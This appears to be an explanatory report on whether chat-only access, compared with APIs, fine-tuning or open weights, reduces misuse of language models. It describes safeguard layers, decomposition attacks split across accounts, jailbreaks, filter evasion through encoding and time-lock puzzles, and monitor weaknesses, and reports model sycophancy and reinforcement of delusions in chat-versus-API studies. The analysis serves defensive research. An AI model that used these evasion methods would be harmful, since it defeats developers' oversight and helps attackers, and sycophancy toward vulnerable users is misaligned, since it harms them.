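# Does offering only a chat product, and not direct model access, reduce misuse?

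## Chat products, APIs and fine-tuning: what each lets a user do

Developers of large language models offer them to the public in several forms. A chat product, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, is a finished application in which the developer sets the instructions, tools and filters around the model. An application programming interface, or API, is a paid service that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and set some of its controls. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, in which they train a private copy of the model further on data the customer uploads and keep that copy on their own servers. Other developers publish a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

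People also use these models for harmful purposes. Fraud and malware are the everyday concerns, and developers now also plan for users who want help with biological weapons. One possible precaution is to offer a powerful model only as a chat product and withhold the API. The reasoning is that a person typing into a chat window can do less with a model than a person whose software controls it. Whether this works is hard to judge because "chat only" combines three things that a developer can supply separately: a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a short list of user controls, and close monitoring of what each user asks for.

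An API also rarely gives users a raw model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both put refusal-trained models behind their APIs, and many of the same safeguards apply there as in their chat products. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra automated checks in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out rules for the company's most capable models that apply wherever it offers them, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic offers a less restricted version, access depends on the customer rather than the interface. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has additional safety measures, to the general public through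 its apps and API, and reserves Mythos for approved partners.

### One request through a chat product

If a user of a chat product asks for help with a laboratory procedure on a dangerous virus, several layers of safeguards can block an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes these layers in unusual detail.

If automated systems have flagged many of a user's recent requests as potentially risky, OpenAI may run additional checks on everything that user sends. For its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI could apply these checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so risky activity in one product could lead to checks on requests in the other. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts that look dangerous.

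In a chat product, the developer writes the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. Anthropic publishes the core of the prompt for Claude's apps, but apparently not all of it. The programmer Simon Willison concluded from Claude's answers about its own context that the product adds unpublished blocks for memory, web search and other tools. He also noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt has a new paragraph ruling out guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. That rule is part of the product, so when a customer uses the same model through the API with a different system prompt, the model still has the refusals it learned in training but not the extra instruction.

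Classifiers then examine the text. These are separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A sentence in an attachment can therefore trigger a block even when the typed message would not.

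If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse it. OpenAI trains the model to refuse in biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors Astra's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes an answer. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.

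The remaining layer is account review, which happens after the fact. Accounts that cross OpenAI's risk thresholds get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company may then add monitoring, move the account to a stricter configuration, or suspend or ban it. Chat products suit this kind of review fairly well because most accounts belong to one person and the developer's own software keeps each conversation in one place.

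### What the API customer takes over

An API customer's software supplies the system prompt and, for many kinds of request, the conversation so far. The customer can therefore edit earlier turns or insert answers the model never gave. APIs have commonly offered sampling controls, which govern how much the wording varies between attempts. Some have also offered prefill, which lets the customer write the opening words of the model's answer, though Anthropic rejects it on Claude Fable 5.2. A program can also repeat a request thousands of times, or split a task into pieces that each look harmless.

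Refusal training and real-time classifiers still apply on the API, but what happens after a block can differ. When a classifier stops a Fable request in Claude's apps, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line takes over by default and the user sees a notice. On the API, another model takes over only if the customer has configured this; otherwise, the customer's software receives a code giving the reason for the stop. Handling this is a small chore for an honest customer, but the code also gives someone probing the filters a signal that a script can log and act on.

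Account controls can be strict on an API. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* (2025) reported that OpenAI began that spring to check the identity of developers who use its API. But an API customer is often a company with its own application, and the person with harmful aims may be a user of that application, about whom OpenAI knows nothing. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the end user. These codes let OpenAI suspend a single user over suspicious cybersecurity traffic, when it might otherwise suspend the entire organisation. For GPT-5, if an organisation repeatedly crossed high-risk thresholds, OpenAI's procedure was to return an error and send a warning email, then end the organisation's access if the requests continued past a deadline, usually seven days. Blocking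 one user's code achieves little unless the customer also stops that person from opening a new account.

Of the safeguards against misuse, review after the fact is the one an API customer can come closest to removing. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers with its approval can instead have zero data retention, under which the company does not store that content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems then evaluate each interaction by itself, whereas some misuse becomes visible only across many, such as when a person repeatedly probes the safeguards, coordinates several accounts, or disguises a threat as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials, where the traffic comes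 from a reputable company's account and only a change in its pattern reveals the theft.

Anthropic first responded by requiring 30 days of data retention in both its apps and its API, starting with Claude Fable 5. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accordingly makes customers agree to share their data with the model's provider before they can use certain models. Banks, hospitals and law firms found such terms hard to accept, and both developers have since designed a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns across interactions while the text is stored in the customer's own cloud. In Anthropic's version, the warnings go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic employees don't have to review them. This seems well suited to cases of stolen credentials, where the customer is the victim, but looks weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model. Until the scheme is ready, eligible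 customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, though the real-time classifiers still run.

Even without a privacy arrangement, an API can make it hard to connect one request to the next. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra to detect agents acting outside their users' instructions. It covers ChatGPT, Codex and the newer of two API interfaces for text, but not the older one. Some requests to the newer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot assemble them into a single trajectory or pause the conversation. Although this monitor is designed to detect misbehavior by models rather than users, a reviewer trying to reconstruct a person's plan from scattered API calls would face much the same problem.

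### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuning customer can alter the model itself. Refusal is a learned behaviour, and further training can weaken it, whether or not the customer intends that. The developer still controls the layers around the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs such checks on all its fine-tuned models. OpenAI also excludes training jobs from zero data retention and stores them until the customer deletes them. The company has moved to close its fine-tuning service, but a customer of a service like it may have more power over the model than an ordinary API user while leaving more evidence than an API user whose requests nobody stores.

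The table sets the hosted forms beside open weights. Its entries describe the usual arrangement, from which individual developers depart.

| Form of access | Who writes the system prompt | Sampling and automation | Editing of the conversation | Training | What the developer can see | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Developer | Developer sets sampling; the product expects a person at the keyboard | User can revise own messages, not the model's answers | None | Conversations, tied to an account | Yes, user by user |
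| API | Customer | Customer sets some controls and can send requests in bulk | Customer can supply the history, including earlier answers | None | Requests and answers, unless the customer has zero data retention; often not the end user | Yes, by organisation, or by end user if the customer sends identifiers |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer | Customer sets some controls and can send requests in bulk | Customer can supply the history, including earlier answers | Customer chooses the data; developer runs the training | Uploaded training data, and the later requests unless zero data retention applies | Yes, because the developer holds the weights |
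| Open weights | User | User, without limit | User, without limit | User, without limit | Nothing | No |

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the general strategy behind all the hosted forms. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them the software. This is meant to prevent users from using the system harmfully, intentionally or not, and from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Use controls can be built into the software, as with refusal training, or they can be procedural, as when a developer vets its customers and monitors what they do.

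Shevlane argues that hosting a system gives its developer control that publishing only part of it cannot. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the full system, while the rest could not generate any text. The developer of a hosted service can set finer limits on use and tighten them later, but cannot recall a file that others have already copied.

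By this standard, a chat product and a plain API are similar. The developer keeps the weights in both, and they differ in how tightly the developer controls use. With a fine-tuning service, the developer gives up some control over modification, and therefore possibly over use as well, since a customer may train the model not to refuse. Shevlane anticipated this and suggested that developers vet proposed modifications. Reproduction is a risk for every hosted form, because a determined customer can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Quotas slow this down, and they matter more on an API, where software can collect answers far faster than a person can by hand.

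His early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to approved users in 2020 through an API and a web interface. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor traffic and block customers who broke the rules. It also wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots, though its documentation suggested that a bot confined to mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. In 2021, then, OpenAI considered free conversation riskier than a narrow application built on the API. Since the chat format itself provides no safety, any safety that a chat product offers today must come from the layers a developer has put around it.

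A finer scale followed from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank based in California. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, set out seven levels:

- Level 0, fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
- Level 1, paper publication: the developer describes the model without releasing it.
- Level 2, query API: outsiders send inputs and receive outputs.
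- Level 3, modular API: outsiders, typically researchers, also learn something about the model's components or training, under controls against modification.
- Level 4, gated download: users must apply or register before they can download the model.
- Level 5, non-gated download: anyone can download it.
- Level 6, fully open: every component is available.

At Levels 2 and 3, the developer can screen requests, log them, limit their number and withdraw access. At Level 4, the developer can easily lose that control. For example, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online a week after the company began taking applications for access.

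Brammer concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on interviews, a survey and the judgment of a working group, not on counts of misuse or tests of models. The scale is also too coarse to compare chat-only access with other hosted access. A chat product would share Level 2 with an ordinary API, and a hosted fine-tuning service has no level, since Level 3 excludes fine-tuning by customers. Most of the difference in access that the scale measures is between hosted models and downloadable ones.

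### What counts as a reduction in misuse

A restriction on access reduces misuse if it makes people with harmful aims succeed less often, need more time, money or skill for each success, get less useful help when they do succeed, or come to the developer's attention sooner. The comparison is with what the same people could do otherwise, such as use another company's API, download an open-weight model, hire someone, or read a textbook.

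Brammer calls part of this baseline "counterfactual possession", the chance that a person could have obtained the same knowledge by other legitimate means. She writes that the people who gain most from published research papers are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. By the same reasoning, withholding a model's API makes little difference to an expert who does not need the help or to a beginner who could not use it.

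OpenAI's threat models for Astra rest on similar comparisons. In biology, the company worries more about sustained help than about a single bad answer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder attackers, and does not expect to stop every individual response. In cybersecurity, it asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for an intrusion. When testers find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse, OpenAI first measures how much prohibited help the jailbreak makes available, then how much it degrades the model's performance. A jailbreak that works every time is less serious than its success rate suggests if it leaves the model too impaired to write a working exploit.

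Anthropic charges for some requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 that its classifiers refuse before any answer appears, including requests about biology. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A few cents per refusal would hardly trouble someone who needs one answer, but the charges add up for anyone running an automated search for a weakness.

Closing an API might make automated attacks harder without stopping a patient person from misusing a chat account. It might also push some people towards open-weight models, where no developer can monitor their use. A fall in recorded abuse on one company's API would be a reduction in misuse only if the same people were not getting comparable help elsewhere.

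## What theory says an interface can withhold

Several theoretical results show that no safeguard can fully control what a model's text conveys. These results apply to both chat products and APIs, since both accept and return text. Other results depend on how many questions a person can ask and whether the developer can tell who is asking, so the form of access can matter more in those cases.

### Filters that judge the text

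To block harmful answers, a developer needs a rule that separates permitted text from forbidden text. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no such rule can be complete if it depends on what the text means. Part of their argument rests on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, and it rules out only a perfect filter. A good one may still be possible, just as antivirus software is useful despite the theorem.

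The other proof doesn't assume unlimited memory. Suppose a model can put its answers into a code that the user knows how to reverse. The coded answer is as harmful as the plain one, so a consistent filter must forbid both. But any permitted text could be the coded form of some forbidden text, and a filter that sees only the answer can't detect which code the user is using, so it must permit everything or forbid everything.

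This proof requires a filter without access to the question and a model that applies the code reliably, which models in 2023 often could not do without extra software. Commercial classifiers often read both sides of the conversation, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters. It also does not cover monitors that read a model's internal activations, like the one OpenAI runs on Astra. A developer could also block any text its classifier cannot interpret, though this would hinder honest users who work with encoded data.

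Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to extend the problem to filters that read the prompt. They assume the filter does much less computation than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter. In their proof, they hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt using a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a long series of computing steps. In the version they use, opening the puzzle means squaring a number t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes, which provide a shortcut. If the model can do t squarings but the filter can't, the model can recover the request while the filter can't distinguish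 the prompt from a harmless one.

The paper proves a similar result for filters on the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model. The proof uses an imagined "oracle" that decides what is harmful and that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

The proofs show that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may seem contrived. That model has to unpack hidden requests and then obey them. A model with sound refusal training might unpack the same request and decline it, which fits their conclusion that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. The result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on filters around an untrusted model than against their use by a developer that can train and inspect its own model.

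All of this applies equally to a chat window and an API, since a user can enter arbitrary text in either. An interface could avoid much of the problem by accepting and returning only text the developer approved in advance, but Glukhov's group points out that the model would then amount to a large lookup table.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even a perfect filter would not stop a person from asking for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, where each part has an ordinary use, and then joining them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It works only if the person knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so it helps a competent programmer more than a beginner.

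A year later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, proposed a way to measure the damage. It treats each answer as evidence that changes an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If that confidence goes from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). By this measure, a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. In the paper's experiment, a small model, Mistral 7B, broke hazardous biology questions into innocent-looking ones and put these to a larger model behind filters. The average leakage was 0.95, against 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak, and the filters raised about a third as many flags.

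They also proved that if a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each answer below ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. A developer that wants to cap the total must limit the number of questions or make each answer less informative, which also makes it less useful to honest users. So a chat product with a tight message quota could in principle answer more fully than an API without one. In practice, ε isn't known for refusal training or classifiers, so nobody can calculate a safe quota from the bound.

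An attacker with a second model can succeed even when parts of the task are harmful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that does not. To produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, they had Claude 3 Opus write a secure version and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, add the flaw. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. With Mistral 7B as the weak model, the success rate rose from 24% to 50%, a smaller proportional gain because Mistral could do more by itself.

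Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but the gap is still large. Because the strong model never had to produce anything forbidden, the method would work even on a model that nobody could jailbreak.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with newer models. It used 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and that safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, and at most 19% under the jailbreaks tested. When a weak model split up the questions and assembled the answers, the rate was 45% to 51%. These were multiple-choice questions, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and building a weapon takes far more than a correct answer. But each attack made at most twelve calls to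 the strong model per question, few enough to type into a chat window by hand. An attacker therefore doesn't need an API for a single task, though an API makes it easier to repeat the process across thousands of them.

### Why a developer may not need a robust model

The opposing argument is that even though some harmful requests will get through, the developer can stop a dangerous project that takes many answers by noticing a single request and banning the user. Suppose a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers and the developer's monitors have a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. The chance of getting all 100 without being caught is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Because the monitors can miss most harmful requests and still work, the developer can set them to raise few false alarms, so people have time to review the suspicious cases. The threat of prosecution may deter others.

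Cybercrime is different because criminals can already hire skilled hackers, so a few harmful answers from a model add little. Most of the danger is that the model makes attacks cheap enough to run in bulk. A developer might therefore tolerate some misuse if it can keep the total volume low.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test this reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hypothetical developer asks testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take to get around the safeguards. Testers who trigger a ban keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score based on another team's measurement of how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then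 compares the total with the time a novice would be willing to spend. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every day, so that a weakness doesn't stay useful for long.

The conclusion depends on the testers being at least as capable and motivated as real attackers, and on the developer fixing problems before the risk crosses its threshold. Clymer and colleagues also limit their example to novices with less than $30,000. A government or a large criminal group could spend more money on accounts and more time searching for weaknesses.

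The argument also weakens as models improve. A model better than human experts at designing toxins might reveal in a few answers what now takes hundreds, giving the developer few chances to notice misuse. People could screen every request to a specialised tool with few users, but this would be impractical for a popular chat product. Monitoring may also drive away legitimate customers, such as a biology student who fears a mistaken ban and prefers a competitor with looser rules. And it does nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

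### An illustration: attempts and bans

Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability p = 0.002, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150 attempts, which a patient person could type by hand, it is 26%. For 5,000 attempts, which would normally take a script, it is nearly 100%.

Now suppose that each attempt also carries a chance b of a ban. To succeed on a given attempt, the attacker must have failed on all the earlier ones without losing the account. Adding up the chances over an unlimited number of attempts gives

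p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)).

This comes to about 17% if b = 0.01 and 95% if b = 0.0001. The table combines a limit on attempts with the chance of a ban.

| Attempts allowed | No bans | b = 0.0001 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 26% | 26% | 14% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 17% |

With good detection, cutting the number of attempts from 5,000 to 150 makes little difference. With poor detection, the same cut reduces the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 26%. A quota therefore helps most where monitoring is weak, such as when an API customer has zero data retention. The formula has no term for how the interface looks, so an API with strict quotas and good monitoring would be safer than a chat product that a script could operate unnoticed.

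Bans matter even more when the attacker needs several answers. If a project takes ten separate successes on one account, the chance of finishing it is about 61% when b = 0.0001, and less than one in ten million when b = 0.01. These figures hold only if the chance of getting each answer doesn't depend on earlier attempts.

### Attackers who learn and return

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many harmful requests, only has to search once and may then succeed almost every time. The ten-answer project becomes nearly as easy as a single answer, unless monitoring catches the later requests or the developer fixes the weakness. The formula can also overstate how much repeated attempts help, because a script that repeats a hopeless method 5,000 times may never succeed.

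Attackers also learn from being blocked. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who split up programming tasks and could see only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Those who stuck to one approach typically succeeded 47.2% of the time. Those who used a standard learning algorithm, which favoured approaches that had got through before, reached 99.4%.

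A developer could withhold feedback that helps attackers learn to evade detection. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) considers a detector that gives the user no feedback, so the chance of evading it on each query does not improve with practice. A developer could flag requests silently and ban the account later, but the user would receive the harmful answers until then. Blocking an answer immediately always reveals something about the detector, whether through a chat window or an API.

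A banned attacker may also be able to open another account, which the formula leaves out. With b = 0.01, an attacker who can keep opening accounts needs six on average to succeed once, and ten accounts raise the chance of success from 17% to 84%. The attacker loses about five accounts for each success, so the delay from bans depends on how long an account takes to replace. Bans add about five hours of work if a new account takes an hour to set up, and about five weeks if identity checks stretch that to a week.

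Monitoring is difficult even when an attacker stays on one account. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless questions.

If the attacker spreads one task over several accounts, even the full record of requests may not be enough to identify the attack. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers or to three strangers who won't, and the service's records can be identical in both cases. Sun and colleagues proved that the developer's chance of stopping such attackers then depends on how honest users behave. If honest users who make similar requests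 have long-standing, recognisable accounts, a monitor can treat new accounts with suspicion. In the best case for the defence, an ideal monitor could stop every attacker who tried only once while wrongly blocking about 0.8% of matching honest requests. But when attackers could retry, 37% succeeded within two attempts and 92% within sixteen. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the monitor can't stop attackers without blocking honest users at the same rate.

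Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report more hopeful results in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which has the same lead author as the GPT-5 experiment. They built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. When they hid simulated cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations, this monitor caught 66% of the attacks and an ordinary monitor caught 55%, with both wrongly refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught people who reused versions of a jailbreak after switching accounts. Its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a popular service would have far more of that traffic than this experiment did.

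The two papers reach different results partly because their limits on mistakes differ. Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to block no more than 0.5% of unrelated requests and 1% of honest requests for the same pieces of code. Under those limits, their adaptation of the grouping method blocked nothing. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse might accept more false refusals, though at a rate of 1.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 15,000 of them.

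Making accounts harder to replace may be more promising. A developer can do this in a chat product or an API by requiring payment, checking identity or reliably linking accounts that belong to the same person. A banned user could find it easier to return to a chat product with free sign-up than to an API that requires a verified organisation and a payment card.

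## The same model tested in its chat product and through its API

If the layers around a chat product make a model more cautious, the same request should get a more cautious answer in the chat product than through the API. Several research groups have tested this by sending the same inputs to both. The answers often differ, but the chat product's answers are not reliably safer. Most of the tests were about ordinary or vulnerable users, not people seeking dangerous help.

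### Seven systems on standard tests

The most careful comparison measured ability more than safety. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered the same questions through a web browser and through the API. It tested seven systems, including GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked each system every question five times by each route.

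Answers could differ for reasons other than the route, so the researchers controlled for as many as they could. They turned off memory, chat history and web search. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they told it not to search. Each run started in a clean browser and each question in a new chat. Because developers sometimes update models without notice, a program waited until every session was ready for each question, then submitted it by both routes within seconds. The researchers also removed the formatting from the chat answers so that one grading system could mark all the answers.

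Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Results were also slightly more consistent through the API. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat products.

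These averages don't show the large differences on some benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. But GPT 5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT on three benchmarks, including the one for social bias.

The largest gap was in sycophancy. The researchers gave each model a person's account of a dispute, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often the model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 56% of the time in the chat product and 27% of the time through the API. Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in their chat products.

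Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat products by adding versions of the products' system prompts that had circulated publicly. This brought the API's consistency close to the chat level, but the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures measure the size of the gap regardless of which route did better, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) Changing the sampling controls had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. But the circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still explain part of the gap.

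The main weakness of the study is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that both routes led to the same model. A model name can cover several checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), and developers generally don't reveal which one answered a particular chat message. The researchers matched the two routes using documentation and the names on the screen. If ChatGPT was running a different variant from the API, part of the gap comes from the difference between the two models. This matters for a developer considering withholding its API, because it could serve the chat variant through the API instead.

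None of the nine benchmarks includes requests for dangerous help. Even if the three-point accuracy gap also applied to harmful tasks, it would be a small obstacle to misuse.

### Users in distress

The difference between the chat product and the API can be much larger in a long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 treat someone drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, starting from 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania. They used each opening message with both models, in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For ChatGPT, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

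Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the scores below are the average totals per reply.

GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in ChatGPT, with a harmful score of 12.7 compared with 7.4 and a protective score of 0.3 compared with 2.4. It scored about 40 times higher in ChatGPT for referring the user to help. But the gap narrowed as the conversations went on, and after the fifteenth turn GPT-4o reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes about as much in ChatGPT as through the API. Whatever was restraining it in ChatGPT seems to have weakened in long conversations, where a vulnerable user probably needs it most.

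GPT-5, by contrast, did slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. Its harmful score was 2.3 in ChatGPT and 2.0 through the API, and its protective score was 3.2 and 5.1 respectively. With only 14 conversations per route, these differences could be due to chance. The two human graders also agreed only moderately overall, with a correlation of 0.41, which fell to 0.09 for harmful advice, the behaviour closest to misuse.

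OpenAI offered the two API versions in this study so that developers and researchers could test the models used in ChatGPT. But it had announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations to a different model, and there was no sign that the API did the same.

The API version of GPT-5 also changed while keeping its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with an August run of SpiralBench, the benchmark their method was based on. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour on the same opening messages. By October, it showed much more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour. Comparing ChatGPT in October with the API in August would have made the chat product look much safer, but the October API scores suggest that the chat product was slightly less safe.

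Refusals also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to track them across more than 400 social issues, because companies' moderation policies are opaque and change often. A comparison of the chat product and the API therefore needs to collect both sets of answers at the same time, and its result may soon be out of date.

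In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent four companies' models the same message of about 120 words from someone who had been hurt in a fight. They collected 30 replies from each model through the API, 30 in text chat and 30 in voice chat. None of the 120 API replies asked about the user's present safety or injuries.

| Company's assistant | Model through the API | Model in the app | Asked about safety: API | Text chat | Voice chat |
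|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT | gpt-audio-1.5 | GPT 5.6 Terra | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Grok | voice-think-fast-1.0 | 4.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The row of zeros may not be due to the route alone, because three of the four companies had a different model behind each route. The API models received recorded speech, so the voice app is a closer comparison than text chat. The GPT app replies came from a task-oriented mode of ChatGPT. A length limit cut off eight of the 30 GPT replies through the API, which would have removed any question at the end.

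The Claude comparison provides the best evidence because the chat product and the API both used Sonnet 5. But Anthropic's API did not accept audio, so Claude received a transcript and measurements of the speaker's pitch, pauses and loudness instead. An injured person would be unlikely to send a message in this form, which may have affected the reply.

On medical advice, the API did as well as text chat and better than voice chat. Every reply through the API and in text chat directed the user to medical care. In voice chat, the number fell to 25 of 30 for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Text and voice chat can therefore behave quite differently within one company's app.

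Both studies examine how well a model protects its user's wellbeing. Failing to ask whether someone is hurt is a fault, but it doesn't make a model more likely to explain how to build a weapon.

### Sensitive and hostile material

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing misuse. In October 2025 the researchers sent 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both by browser and by API. They used 20 statements each on religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, and 20 on other subjects such as violence, drugs and crime. Some were plain requests for harmful help, including how to kill a country's leader. Others were expressions of prejudice or ordinary questions about history, and none of the 100 used a jailbreak.

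Two of the researchers together compared each pair of answers and decided which was more "moderated", which could mean avoiding the question or adding warnings. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 separately made the same comparisons. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge found one answer more moderated than the other.

| Judge | Gemini: chat product | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: chat product | ChatGPT: API |
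|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges leaned towards finding the chat products stricter, but they disagreed greatly about how often. The human judges saw a difference in only ten pairs for Gemini and four for ChatGPT. Claude may have been counting caveats that the researchers considered harmless. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the browser as through the API, which left more room for such caveats.

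A fourth judge, a classifier that marked each answer separately, matched the other three for ChatGPT but not for Gemini. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's browser answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the figures were 78% in the browser and 89% through the API.

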